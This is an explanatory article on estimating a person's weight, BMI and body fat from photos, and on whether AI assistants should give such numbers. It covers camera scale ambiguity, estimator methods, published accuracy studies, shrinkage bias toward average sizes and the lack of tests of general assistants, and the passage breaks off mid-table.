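# Should AI assistants estimate body weight and shape from users' photos?

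## How can a photo reveal a person's weight?

Some people upload full-length photos of themselves to general-purpose AI chat systems and ask how much they weigh, what their body fat is, or whether they look too big. Chat systems that accept images as well as text are vision-language assistants, or "assistants" for short. They differ from purpose-built estimators, which are models trained specifically to predict weight, or a closely related measure, from images.

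The assistant can answer the question about weight in four ways:

- A direct estimate gives one number, such as "about 70 kg".
- A refusal openly declines to estimate.
- A hedged range gives a lower and an upper value and states the uncertainty.
- A deflection turns to the user's purpose, a way of measuring or a source of help instead of giving a number.

The usefulness of an estimate depends on how much a photo can show about a body, and photos show some physical features far better than others.

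### Weight, fat and shape

In everyday use, weight is the number of kilograms a bathroom scale shows. Body mass index (BMI) is that number divided by the square of height in metres, so someone who weighs 69.4 kg and is 1.70 m tall has a BMI of 24. Doctors commonly define overweight as a BMI of 25 or more and obesity as a BMI of 30 or more.

Body fat percentage is the share of body weight that is fat. A 70 kg person with 30% body fat carries about 21 kg of fat. Researchers usually check estimates of body fat against dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a scan that distinguishes fat from lean tissue by how strongly each absorbs X-rays of two energies. *Beyond BMI* (Zhou, Charton and colleagues, 2026) puts DXA's own error at 1.6 percentage points, compared with a more elaborate laboratory method.

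Waist size is the distance around the trunk, usually measured with a tape. Body shape is the loosest of these terms and covers the proportions of the body's outline and where its bulk sits.

BMI uses only weight and height, so it cannot distinguish fat from muscle or show where the fat is. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a muscular person whose high BMI suggests a metabolic risk that may not exist. Porterfield, Shapoval and colleagues (2024) point out in *Digital Biometry as an Obesity Diagnosis Tool* that fat around the internal organs raises the risk of disease more than overall bulk does, and that some people with a normal BMI develop complications associated with obesity. Waist size is a better guide to fat around the organs, although a tape measure cannot distinguish it from fat under the skin.

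A photo shows the outline of a person's body, which BMI does not measure, but it does not show the weight the user asked about.

### Why one photo has no scale

A camera records how large something appears, and apparent size depends on distance as well as on real size. In the simplest description, the pinhole camera, light from the person travels in straight lines through a single point and lands on a sensor behind it. Similar triangles then give:

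image height = focal length × real height ÷ distance

The focal length is the distance between the pinhole and the sensor. If a person 1.70 m tall stands three metres from a phone with a focal length of 5 mm, their image on the sensor is 2.83 mm tall. A person 1.75 m tall standing 9 cm further back produces an image of the same height. If the taller person is an enlarged copy of the shorter one, their whole outlines match.

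Computer-vision researchers have long known that a single image cannot determine both a person's size and their distance from the camera. Better models have not removed this limit, and *MetricPose* (Zhu, Modi and colleagues, 2026) still reports it. *DuoMo* (2026), which describes a system for reconstructing human movement, illustrates it with several three-dimensional bodies of different heights that all line up perfectly with the same picture. Giving the system the person's true height reduced its errors in locating the joints and the body surface by 10%.

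For weight the consequences are worse than for height, because height enters twice. Rearranging the definition of BMI gives:

weight = BMI × height²

Suppose an estimator correctly judges a person's build and puts their BMI at 24. If the person is 1.70 m tall, they weigh 24 × 1.70² = 69.4 kg. But if the estimator takes their height to be 1.75 m, it will calculate a weight of 24 × 1.75² = 73.5 kg. The 3% error in height causes a 6% error in weight.

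If the only clue to a person's height is their sex, the range of possible weights is wide. *BLADE* (2024) cites a height range of 150.6 to 178.84 cm for 95% of women and 163.2 to 193.6 cm for 95% of men. At a BMI of 24, those heights correspond to 54 to 77 kg for a woman and 64 to 90 kg for a man.

An estimator can get the missing scale from the scene. It can use an object of known size at the same distance as the person, or the camera's height and tilt if the person's feet are visible on the floor. A phone with a depth sensor can measure the distance directly. The camera's height and tilt are rarely known for an ordinary photo uploaded to a chat, but the photo may well contain a door or a light switch of roughly standard size.

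The other source is prior knowledge of how big people usually are. According to *Metric-Scale Truncation-Robust Heatmaps for 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2020), only such knowledge, of people and of other familiar objects, can resolve the ambiguity in a single picture. It is a weak substitute for measurement. In *What Face and Body Shapes Can Tell About Height*, Günel, Rhodin and Fua (2018) tested how well height can be predicted from pictures. Taller people have slightly different proportions from shorter ones, such as head size relative to the shoulders, and proportions stay the same when the distance changes. The researchers collected about 100,000 usable pictures of film and television actors with published heights and trained neural networks to predict height from the face and body. Separate networks for men and women were off by 5.56 cm on average, which was 0.35 cm better than ignoring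 the picture and guessing the average height for the person's sex (5.91 cm).

An estimator that relies on typical sizes also tends to overestimate small values and underestimate large ones, an error known as shrinkage towards the average. *Gravity as a Reference for Estimating a Person's Height from Video* (2019) reports that statistical methods bias their estimates towards the average human height. Zhu and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a model reconstructs a child as an adult standing further away. In their simulation, a leading model misjudged the distance to a short figure five metres from the camera by more than four metres.

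Asking for the user's height is much easier than any of these methods. Most adults know their height to within a few centimetres, and a user who types "I'm 1.70 m" next to the photo removes most of the scale problem. The assistant still has to judge the person's build from the photo.

### From pixels to kilograms

Engineers have tried several methods for estimating weight from an image. These methods differ in how much of the body they use and what other information they require.

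The most modest method uses only the face. It relies on regression, in which engineers collect photos of people whose weight or BMI they know, then adjust a formula that turns image features into a number until its outputs are as close as possible to the known values. Early systems used features picked in advance, such as the width of the cheekbones relative to the jaw. *Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (2026) recounts how Wen and Guo took this approach in 2013 with 14,500 face photos. In newer systems, a neural network takes in the pixels themselves and learns which features matter during training. Face images are easy to find because most profile pictures and video calls show the face, but full cheeks are only indirect evidence about the rest of the body.

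Regression from a whole-body image works the same way, but with more of the body to measure. Jiang and Guo assembled photos of 2,950 people with known BMI, located the joints in each picture, used them to compute body proportions, and fitted a formula to estimate BMI from those proportions. *Digital Scale* (Manichand, Deuber and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. Participants in a commercial weight-loss programme had submitted full-length photos, each with a photo of their scale's reading, and 25,353 of them agreed to let researchers use the pictures. The team discarded images in which the person was too small in the frame or stood in an odd position, and trained a neural network on the remaining 71,322 to estimate BMI.

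Manichand and colleagues also cropped each photo in three ways, to show the full body, the head and shoulders, or only the face, which made for a fair comparison because the people were the same. The error grew as the crop showed less of the body, from 7.9% with the full body to 11.1% with the face alone. They list among the limits of their method that the photos were taken from varying distances and contained nothing of known size. They suggest that users could hold up a credit card or a sheet of paper for scale.

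The way such a network learns also contributes to shrinkage. Training penalised the square of each error, so one large error counted more than several small ones. Under that rule, when a photo leaves room for doubt, the safest estimate is the average BMI of everyone who looks roughly like the person pictured, so someone who is heavier than they look will get a number that is too low.

Instead of letting a network find its own features, one can measure the outline. Sekar (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Monocular Human Body Measurement Under Weak Calibration*, did this with a laptop camera. An object of known size in the picture sets the scale, software separates the person from the background, and the width of the waist comes from a front view and its depth from a side view. Treating the waist as an ellipse with half-width a and half-depth b gives its circumference:

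C ≈ π [3(a + b) − √((3a + b)(a + 3b))]

For a waist 30 cm wide and 22 cm deep, the formula gives a circumference of about 82 cm. A loose shirt that stands 2 cm off the body all round makes the outline 34 cm wide and 26 cm deep, which raises the result to 95 cm. Sekar tested only four people, but one of them wore a loose garment, and the method estimated that person's waist at 37.1 inches, compared with a tape measurement of 29. For another participant, it estimated 37.6 inches, compared with a true 37.5.

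Larger silhouette systems replace the ellipse with a trained network. *Human Body Measurement Estimation with Adversarial Augmentation* (Ruiz, Bellver and colleagues, 2022) describes one called BMnet, which the researchers trained on front and side outlines of about 2,000 people in tight clothing, whom they had also scanned in three dimensions. It outputs 14 measurements, including waist, chest and hip girth. BMnet can't estimate a person's weight because it requires weight as an input. It also requires height, which the researchers included to remove the ambiguity of scale.

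A more ambitious approach reconstructs the whole body in three dimensions. It usually relies on a parametric body model, which works like an adjustable digital mannequin. The best known, SMPL, starts with an average body surface made of 6,890 points. A short list of numbers, often ten, adjusts its shape, and further numbers set its pose. The possible deformations come from scans of real people. Software looks for the settings that make the mannequin fit the photo, then measures the mannequin. *Accurate 3D Body Shape Regression using Metric and Semantic Attributes* (2022) uses this method to estimate height and the girth of the chest, waist and hips. *SAM 3D Body* (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model that separates the skeleton from the surface around it, so that bone length and the bulk around the bones can vary independently.

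Weight can be calculated from volume. *Estimation of 3D Body Shape and Clothing Measurements* (2022) multiplies the volume of the digital body by an average density of 0.985 kg per litre, so a body of 70.4 litres weighs 69.4 kg. Using one density for everybody introduces some error, because muscle is denser than fat, but errors in scale matter more. If the software takes a person of 1.70 m to be 1.75 m and keeps the proportions, it enlarges the body in width and depth as well as in height. Volume grows with the cube of height, so the weight estimate rises by 9%, to 75.7 kg. The earlier calculation gave only 6% because it held BMI fixed, whereas here the proportions are fixed and BMI rises from 24 to 24.7. An error in scale therefore affects BMI slightly, but it does not affect pure proportions such as the ratio of waist to height.

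Some systems combine these methods. In *Advancing Smart Malnutrition Monitoring*, Marisetty, Raj M and colleagues (2023) predict weight from three sets of features, taken from the face, the body and a three-dimensional reconstruction, along with the person's height and sex. They obtained height by counting pixels, which worked only because their camera stayed in one place. *Body Weight Estimation Using Virtual Anthropometric Measurements From a Single Image* (2023) also combines features of the face and figure with measurements from a reconstructed body.

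Estimating body fat requires a more controlled procedure. Zhou and colleagues at Google built PhotoScan, a research system that estimates body fat from one front photo and one side photo. Few people have both a DXA scan and suitable phone photos, so the team began with 35,323 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, who had both DXA and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. They used the MRI scans to reconstruct each person's outer surface and rendered it as artificial front and side views. They trained a neural network on these views, using the DXA measurements as the correct values. They then trained it further on phone photos of 677 volunteers, which they cropped and converted to grey to resemble the artificial views.

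PhotoScan also takes sex, height and weight as inputs. To test what the photo adds, the researchers compared PhotoScan with a model that used only age, sex, height and weight. That model missed the DXA value by 3.44 percentage points on average, and PhotoScan missed it by 2.15. The photo therefore adds information about fat, but PhotoScan relies on facts that a person who asks "How much do I weigh?" has not supplied.

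### How an assistant arrives at a number

An assistant normally estimates weight without any of this measuring. In its general design, which is familiar from open models such as LLaVA, a neural network called an image encoder converts the photo into lists of numbers that represent what is in it. A language model takes these numbers together with the user's words and generates a reply one piece of text at a time. It generates "70 kg" in the same way as the rest of the sentence. The number draws on associations between how bodies look and the figures people write about them, which the model learned from pictures with accompanying text.

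If the user mentions a height, the assistant processes it as more text, which shifts the reply. A capable assistant may judge the person's build first and then explicitly calculate weight as BMI × height². But its design doesn't require this, and a user who sees only "about 70 kg" can't tell whether the assistant calculated it. Because generating text usually involves some randomness, the same photo can also produce different numbers each time.

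An assistant can do better than association if it can call a measuring tool. *ChatHuman* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built on LLaVA. Its language model selects from 22 tools for analysing people in pictures, depending on the request. For a question about body size, it runs a program that fits a three-dimensional body to the photo. The program outputs ten shape numbers that the language model can't interpret, so further software converts them into a written description of height, weight and the girth of the chest, waist and hips. The language model then receives this description as "clues", along with the user's question and a warning that the clues may be inaccurate.

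The language model can override the tool's estimates. In one training example, the tool estimates that a man is 1.82 m tall and weighs 80.2 kg, but the target answer is 1.98 m and 87.3 kg. The model is meant to use general knowledge and the rest of the picture to correct a reading that makes no sense.

Lin's team tested this on 100 photos of people with known measurements. The tool cut the language model's average error from 16.5 to 6.1 cm for the chest, from 17.6 to 6.4 cm for the hips and from 22.9 to 13.0 cm for the waist. The error for height stayed at 6.7 cm, and the error for weight rose slightly, from 10.1 to 10.4 kg. That was still better than the tool alone, which missed weight by 13.9 kg.

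The language model in this experiment was small, and today's assistants are much stronger, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about current products. Fitting a body to the photo greatly improved the estimates of girths but not those of height or weight, which is roughly what one would expect if the remaining difficulty was the photo's lack of scale. The labels may also be partly responsible. Lin and colleagues note that most heights in their training data are the official figures for models and celebrities, who may be wearing seven-inch heels in the picture.

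### How researchers count the errors

Studies of photo estimates report their errors in several ways, and a method can score well on one measure and poorly on another. An example with four invented people shows how each measure works.

| True weight | Estimate | Difference | Error as % of true weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg | 56 kg | +6 kg | 12.0% |
| 60 kg | 62 kg | +2 kg | 3.3% |
| 80 kg | 79 kg | −1 kg | 1.3% |
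| 110 kg | 101 kg | −9 kg | 8.2% |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. Here it is (6 + 2 + 1 + 9) ÷ 4 = 4.5 kg. The MAE is in BMI points for BMI and in percentage points for body fat.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is 6.2%. It is the average of the errors after each is expressed as a percentage of the true value, so a 6 kg error counts for more if the person weighs 50 kg than if they weigh 110 kg. A MAPE for BMI is not quite comparable with a MAPE for weight, because converting BMI to weight also requires the person's height.

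Limits of agreement are the band within which about 95% of the differences between two measuring methods fall, usually calculated as the average difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations. In the table, the average difference is only −0.5 kg because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel, but the limits run from about 13 kg too low to 12 kg too high. Four people are far too few for a serious calculation. The near-zero average also doesn't show that the lightest person's estimate was too high and the heaviest person's too low, which is shrinkage toward the average again. Limits of agreement are always wider than the MAE suggests. PhotoScan's MAE is 2.15 percentage points, but its standard deviation is 2.90, so its limits lie between five and six points on either side of the DXA value.

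The share of estimates within 10% of true weight is perhaps the easiest measure to apply to oneself, because it shows how often an estimate is roughly right. In the table, it is three out of four. This share can be low even when the average error is small. Porterfield and colleagues describe a phone app that estimated the weight of 480 children with a MAPE of 5.06%, but only 69.2% of its estimates were within 10% of the true weight.

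## How accurate are estimates from photos?

Accuracy depends heavily on the photos. When the photos meet set requirements, tools built for the task are off by about 8% on average for BMI and by two to four percentage points for body fat. Researchers have published almost no data from which to estimate the error for general-purpose assistants.

### Weight and BMI

The largest published test is of Digital Scale, the estimator that Manichand and colleagues trained on photos from a weight-loss programme. The full collection has 84,963 images that 25,353 people took of themselves on their own phones over more than a decade.

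WayBetter, the company behind the programme, asked participants for their height once, at the start, and for their weight with every photo. To deter cheating, the photo of the scale had to include a randomly assigned word on a piece of paper, and human referees reviewed each submission. The weights are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the heights are self-reported. Someone who adds 2 cm to a true height of 1.70 m lowers their recorded BMI by 2.3%, so part of the measured error may come from the reference values rather than the estimates.

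Before training, software removed 13,642 images, about 16% of the total. It located the person in each picture and marked 17 points on the body, such as the shoulders and wrists. An image failed if the person filled too little of the frame (12,402 images), if the points formed an unusual posture (2,052), or if the software's confidence that it had found a person was too low (513). Some images failed more than one check. For the posture check, the software sorted the images into four groups, and WayBetter staff reviewed each group and decided whether to keep it. They kept images of people who stood upright and faced the camera, including nearly 40,000 of people with their arms raised to hold the camera. They dropped pictures taken from unusual angles, such as selfies from above.

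The phone app that the team built applies similar checks before it gives an estimate. A chat system normally accepts whatever the user uploads.

The researchers set aside 15% of the images for testing, and nobody in the test set also appeared in the training set. The last column of the table converts the percentage error for a 72 kg person of known height.

| Part of the body shown | MAPE | Average error in BMI | Average error in weight | Same percentage at 72 kg |
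|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full body | 7.9% | 2.56 points | 7.29 kg | 5.7 kg |
| Head and shoulders | 9.1% | 2.97 points | 8.41 kg | 6.6 kg |
| Face only | 11.1% | 3.66 points | 10.38 kg | 8.0 kg |

The errors in the fourth column are larger than those in the fifth because the participants were heavy. An average error of 7.29 kg, or 7.9%, implies a typical weight of around 90 kg. Estimates from the face were surprisingly accurate, as hiding everything below the neck added only about 2.3 kg to the error for a 72 kg person.

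The 5.7 kg is an average. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two in five people of that weight would get an estimate that is off by more. An error of 2.56 BMI points is also large compared with the medical categories. The overweight range is only five points wide, so an estimator could easily put a person with a BMI of 28 in the obese range. Manichand and colleagues give this as a reason why clinical use needs further research.

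The kilogram figures also assume that someone has supplied the person's height. Digital Scale estimates BMI, and its average error in kilograms is 2.85 times its average error in BMI points. Weight is BMI times height squared, and 2.85 is about the square of 1.69 m, so the team evidently converted BMI to weight using the heights participants had reported. An estimator that also has to infer height will do worse.

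The accuracy of an estimate from a photo depends on what the system uses for scale. *A comparative analysis of human and AI performance in forensic estimation* describes a system that reconstructs a person's body in three dimensions, and calls the real-world size of the raw reconstructions "highly inaccurate". The researchers rescaled each body so that the distance between the pupils matched the average for the person's sex, which is 6.17 cm for women, with a standard deviation of 0.36 cm. If a woman is 1.70 m tall and her pupils are one standard deviation further apart than average, her rescaled body would be 1.61 m tall, and a weight calculated from its volume would be about 16% too low.

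Digital Scale was also much less accurate on photos from another source. Its error rose from 7.9% to 13.4% when the team tested it, without further training, on Jiang and Guo's public collection. For a person weighing 72 kg, an error of 13.4% is 9.6 kg. The error of a smaller version of the network rose from 11.7% to 23.1%. When the team trained the larger network further on part of the new collection, its error fell to 8.6%. The 7.9% error therefore applies to photos like those in the weight-loss programme, and 13.4% is probably closer to the error a stranger would get with a different kind of photo.

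Other estimators perform similarly when researchers train and test them on the same collection of photos. *SinBMI* (Noy, Sagi and Spingarn Eliezer) reports an error of 9.4% on about 10,000 public images, many from Reddit posts about dieting. The people pictured had reported their own heights and weights. The model did worst on the thinnest and heaviest people.

Manichand and colleagues also list earlier studies, with average errors ranging from 1.2 to 3.8 BMI points. The lowest error comes from a silhouette-based study of only 161 people. These averages are hard to compare because they depend on how much BMI varies within each sample. If everyone in a sample has a BMI between 22 and 26, even an estimator that always outputs 24 will be off by at most two points.

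WayBetter had a stake in the result. Manichand and colleagues published the study in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026, and three of the seven researchers list the company among their affiliations in that version. The team released its code but cannot publish the photos or the model trained on them because of privacy commitments, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the main test.

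### Body fat

In one respect, body fat percentage is easier to estimate from a photo than weight. It is a proportion, so an estimator can scale every figure to the same size without losing information needed for the estimate.

*Smartphone camera based assessment of adiposity* (Majmudar, Chandra and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a neural network that estimates body fat from one front and one back photo. Staff at two American research centres photographed 134 healthy adults aged 21 to 76, with BMIs from 18.5 to 51.6, and the researchers compared the network's estimates with DXA scans. The average error was 2.16 percentage points, and the limits of agreement ran from −5.5 to +4.7 points. Guessing the average body fat for each participant's sex would have been off by roughly 5.5 points.

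The photo estimates were also more accurate than those from three bathroom scales that estimate fat by passing a weak current through the body. The scales' estimates differed from the DXA value by 4.5 to 5.9 points. The comparison favoured the photos somewhat, because the network was trained on DXA values and then tested against them. Majmudar and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias.

The lead researcher and several others worked for Amazon, which sold the method as part of its Halo health product. According to Fierce Biotech's *Amazon Halo's AI-powered body fat calculator on par with lab-quality devices*, Amazon sponsored the study.

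A single photo from the side can also be enough to estimate body fat. In *Digital Single-Image Smartphone Assessment of Total Body Fat and Abdominal Fat*, Farina, Orlandi and colleagues (2022) photographed 158 healthy white adults in Rome and estimated their fat in kilograms, without using body weight. Compared with DXA, the limits of agreement were −4.3 to +4.9 kg for women and −4.9 to +3.9 kg for men. For a woman of the sample's average weight, 66.8 kg, an error of 4.9 kg is about seven percentage points of body fat. The phone app is available to the public, but the method is patented and its equations are proprietary.

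Tinsley, Rodriguez and colleagues used many images of each person instead of one or two in *Smartphone three-dimensional imaging for body composition assessment using non-rigid avatar reconstruction* (2024). Their 131 participants turned on the spot with small steps, about 1.7 metres from a phone on a tripod that took pictures throughout. Software combined the pictures into a digital body, measured its girths and calculated body fat from them. The average error was about 3.5 percentage points, and the limits of agreement were nearly nine points on either side of the average difference. The researchers work at Texas Tech University and the Pennington Biomedical Research Center in Louisiana, but the software and the body-fat formulas belong to a company, Prism Labs.

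The least favorable result comes from Qiao, De Lucia Rolfe and colleagues (2024), a largely academic team at the University of Cambridge. *Prediction of total and regional body composition from 3D body shape* used DXA scans and body measurements from 12,435 adults in the Fenland study in eastern England. The team fitted a digital body to the outline of each scan, using height, waist and hip measurements taken by staff, and trained a model to predict body fat from that digital body. On 6,102 follow-up scans, the limits of agreement for body fat were −6.7 to +6.2 points.

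The team then tried the model on 119 other adults, using digital bodies built from four phone photos. The limits widened to −9.2 to +12.5 points. When the researchers used DXA outlines and measured girths for the same people, the limits were −7.2 to +9.5, so a good part of the added error came from reconstructing the body from photos. The photo-based volumes differed from measured volumes by 5.4 litres on average, even after overestimates and underestimates had partly cancelled. At typical body density, that is about 5 kg.

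| Study | People | Images | Limits of agreement with DXA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majmudar and colleagues | 134 | Front and back photos | −5.5 to +4.7 points |
| Farina and colleagues | 158 | One side photo | About ±4 to 5 kg of fat |
| Tinsley and colleagues | 131 | Series during a full turn | About ±9 points |
| Qiao and colleagues | 119 | Four photos | −9.2 to +12.5 points |

The studies that used more images did not have smaller errors. The samples and methods differ too much to say why, but the study with the most obvious commercial interest had the narrowest limits in percentage points. The Amazon, Texas and Cambridge studies also share a co-author, Steven Heymsfield of Pennington.

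Much of the accuracy may come from information other than the photo. In *A method for measuring human body composition using digital images*, Affuso, Pradhan and colleagues (2018) predicted the body fat of 226 adults from their age, sex, race and BMI alone. The predictions correlated with DXA scans at 0.86 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Adding body volume and shape from photos raised the correlation only to 0.88. For the 97 children in the study, the photos raised it more, from 0.70 to 0.81. In the Fenland data, height and weight explained 74% of the variation in body fat, and adding body shape raised this to 82%.

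### Why a casual selfie would do worse

In all four validation studies in the table, participants wore minimal or close-fitting clothes and held a set pose. This was usually the "A" pose, with the legs apart and the arms away from the sides so that the edges of the trunk were visible. For the side view in the Rome study, participants stood with their legs together and their arms straight along the body. The phone was at a fixed distance or within a narrow range, and someone other than the participant usually handled it. Tinsley's participants had also fasted overnight and avoided exercise for a day.

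These rules matter because an estimator can measure only the visible outline. Loose fabric makes the body look bigger, as it did for Sekar's participant in the loose garment, and an arm across the waist hides the part of the trunk that best indicates body fat. A phone held high makes the head and shoulders look large and the legs small. Kim (2023) found in *Multi View Body Image Based Prediction of Body Mass Index* that a BMI model was fairly insensitive to posture but more sensitive to clothing.

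Majmudar and colleagues list conditions that may make their estimates inaccurate: long sleeves, trousers, loose clothes, very dark or bright pictures, a tilted or distant camera, flexed muscles, a held-in stomach, a recent large meal and a recent hard workout. Someone who takes a photo of themselves in a gym mirror may meet four or five of these conditions.

The researchers also selected their participants. Majmudar and colleagues screened 406 people and found 199 eligible. They excluded people with heart failure, recent doses of certain diuretics, prosthetic limbs or breast augmentation, all of which can make a body's outline a less reliable guide to its fat. Shape may mislead an estimator even in healthy people. *Assessing body composition via a smartphone computer vision application* gives the example of people of normal weight who have a lot of fat and little muscle, sometimes called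 "skinny fat".

Digital Scale is closer to ordinary use because participants took their own pictures in their own surroundings. But they were following instructions, and referees could reject photos that broke the rules.

### Right for the group, wrong for the person

Several of these studies describe their methods in terms that a user could easily misread. Tinsley and colleagues report that their estimates are "equivalent" to DXA. *Advances in the estimation of body fat percentage* (Ferreira, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) concludes that photos can be interchangeable with DXA. Farina and colleagues call their errors negligible.

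The equivalence that Tinsley and colleagues tested concerns averages. One of their two formulas gave the 131 participants an average body fat of 29.7%, and DXA gave 29.9%. The differences for individual people had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in an average. The uncertainty of the average difference is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

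4.5 ÷ √131 ≈ 0.4 points

A researcher comparing two large groups can work with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. A single user faces the full 4.5.

The errors that Farina and colleagues call "negligible" are also differences between averages. By one of their measures, the difference is less than 0.1 kg, but the same method could be more than 4 kg off for an individual.

Retaking the photo does little to improve accuracy. When Tinsley and colleagues scanned the same people twice, the typical difference between scans was only 0.5 to 0.7 points. Most of a person's error therefore stays the same from one scan to the next, probably because the formula doesn't fit their build. A user who gets 31% three times in a row may conclude that the number is accurate, although their true value could be 25%.

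### Tests of general assistants

None of these results shows what happens when someone uploads a photo to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found no test that compared such an assistant's estimates of weight, height, BMI or body fat with measurements of the people in the photos. It also found no test of whether the estimates change when a user repeats the question, rewords it or mentions a number. The search may have missed some tests, and AI companies may have run others without publishing them.

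The closest thing to a direct test concerns body type. In *A Somatotype Classification Approach Based on Generative AI and Frontal Images*, researchers photographed 50 volunteers from the front and took ten body measurements of each. They used the measurements to assign each person a somatotype, a classification of physique by fatness, muscularity and slenderness. GPT-4 chose the right class from the photo 78% of the time on average, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-60s to the high 80s. A system that combined GPT-4's descriptions with a separately trained image network reached 97%, but that result is little evidence of how an assistant would perform on its own. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and recognising a heavy build is much easier than estimating a person's weight.

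Lin and colleagues' 2024 experiment tested a small open model whose weight estimates were off by 10.1 kg on average. This is not clearly better than guessing without the photo. In Farina and colleagues' sample, a program that answered 67 kg for every woman and 80 kg for every man would have been off by roughly 10 kg for women and 9 kg for men. The two samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it shows why a test of assistants needs such a baseline.

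Researchers have tested newer assistants on photos of food, which present a similar problem of scale. *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* reports average errors in estimated food weight of 36% for ChatGPT, 37% for Claude and 65% for Gemini. These percentages do not apply to body weight. One plate can easily hold five times as much food as another, but most adults weigh within a factor of two of each other, so guessing a typical weight gives a much smaller percentage error for adults than for food.

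*Validity and Reliability of Photo-Based AI Estimates of Meal Calories and Macronutrients* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each photo showed a coin beside the plate for scale, and the assistants had to give one number, not a range. As in the body-fat studies, their estimates did not differ significantly from the reference values on average but varied widely for individual meals.

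*Can ChatGPT rate body-related images like humans?* (2026) examined how ChatGPT rates the emotional tone of pictures of bodies, but not estimates of body size. The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are, and the number of sample ratings in the prompt.

Digital Scale's 7.9% does not fill this gap, because an assistant's errors could be larger or smaller than those of a purpose-built estimator. Digital Scale's network was trained on tens of thousands of photos with known weights, and it rejects photos that fail its checks. An assistant may have had no comparable training. But it has learned from a far wider range of images, can recognise a door frame or a kitchen counter, and can use a height that the user mentions.

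Testing the assistants' accuracy directly would not be difficult. Researchers could weigh and measure a few hundred people, collect the sort of photos that people upload, and ask each assistant about every photo several times. They could then add a hint, such as "I think I'm about 60 kg", and see how far the estimate moves. An estimate that moves towards the user's number would seem to confirm it independently while adding no information.

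### How well people judge weight

Human guesses, an obvious standard of comparison, are not especially accurate. Anglemyer's *Visual Estimation of Body Weight* compared emergency department staff's guesses with patients' weights on a digital scale. The correlation with true weight was 0.83 for senior doctors, 0.81 for doctors in training, 0.79 for paramedics and 0.78 for nurses. Doctors and nurses also guessed too low on average, which a correlation does not show. The staff saw the patients in person, so they had better clues to size than a photo offers.

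Affuso and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which trained and untrained observers judged people's body fat from photographs or in person. The observers' estimates were compared with underwater weighing, an older laboratory method of measuring body fat, with correlations ranging from 0.56 to 0.83.

People know their own weight much better. In Anglemyer's study, the weights that 392 patients reported had a correlation of 0.98 with their actual weights and were only slightly too high on average. The study's confidence intervals imply that the staff's errors were spread two and a half to three times as widely as the patients' errors.

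Self-reports are also biased. Manichand and colleagues note that people tend to underreport their BMI. But someone who has weighed themselves in recent months probably already has a better estimate of their weight than a photo could give.

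## Whose bodies are misjudged, and in which direction?

An average error can hide large differences between people. An estimator or assistant can serve a group badly in three ways:

- Larger errors: its estimates miss by more for that group. They might be off by 3 kg for men and 6 kg for women.
- Errors in one direction: its estimates for the group are usually too high or usually too low. They might be off by 4 kg for both sexes, but err either way for men and almost always upwards for women.
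- Harsher comments: its numbers are equally good for everyone, but some people also get a warning, a diet tip or a less flattering description.

Most papers report the mean absolute error, which measures only the size of the errors. Researchers have to average the differences with their plus and minus signs to see whether estimates tend to be too high or too low, and compare the assistants' replies to find harsher comments.

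### Why thin people get numbers that are too high

Because of the way they learn, most estimators shrink their estimates toward the average, so they tend to overestimate the size of smaller people and underestimate the size of larger people.

With least-squares training, which penalises squared errors, the ideal formula gives the average BMI of everyone who could look like the person in the photo. Let y be the true BMI and ŷ the estimate. The remaining error, y − ŷ, has no correlation with ŷ, because any correlation would leave room to improve the formula by adjusting ŷ. The covariance of ŷ and y, which measures how much they vary together, therefore equals the variance of ŷ alone. R², the share of variance explained, is the variance of ŷ divided by the variance of y. The best straight line through the estimates, plotted against the true values, then has this slope:

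slope = Cov(ŷ, y) ÷ Var(y) = Var(ŷ) ÷ Var(y) = R²

For a person of a given true BMI, the average estimate along that line is:

estimate = average BMI + R² × (true BMI − average BMI)

Suppose the average BMI is 28 and estimates from photos have an R² of 0.7. A person with a BMI of 16 would then get an estimate of 28 + 0.7 × (16 − 28) = 19.6 on average. Doctors usually count anything below 18.5 as underweight, so the estimate would place a dangerously thin person in the healthy range. At a height of 1.70 m, that person weighs 46 kg, but the estimate corresponds to 57 kg.

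| True BMI | Average estimate, R² = 0.5 | R² = 0.7 | R² = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 17.2 |
| 22 | 25.0 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| 28 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 34 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| 40 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 38.8 |

The pull toward the average is strongest for people furthest from it, whose weight is most likely to be a medical concern. Ordinary test results can hide this error. Among people who receive an estimate of 19.6, the average true BMI is 19.6, because most of them are slim and healthy. The error appears only when researchers sort people by their true BMI. Very thin people are also rare. If they make up 1% of a test set, three extra points of error for each of them raise the average error by only 0.03.

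The average in the formula comes from the people in the training photos, who may be quite unlike the user. For Digital Scale, Manichand and colleagues report an average error of 2.56 BMI points, or 7.9%, which implies a typical BMI of about 32 among the participants. An estimator trained on such people would tend to overestimate even a BMI of 25. The paper doesn't give errors by BMI, so the size of the overestimate is unknown.

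An assistant doesn't normally learn to estimate body weight by least squares, so the formula may not hold for it. But any guesser that falls back on typical sizes when unsure about a photo will make similar errors.

### What the published errors show about body size

Few papers report errors by BMI category. The most detailed figures come from Siddiqui, Rattani and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of Bias of Facial Analysis based BMI Prediction Models*. They trained five neural networks to estimate BMI from the face, using 9,600 photos divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They balanced the numbers of normal-weight, overweight and obese people, and tested the networks on 3,996 other photos. The table gives the average error in BMI points across the five networks.

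| Group | Normal weight | Overweight | Obese | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 3.07 | 2.69 | 4.81 | 3.53 |
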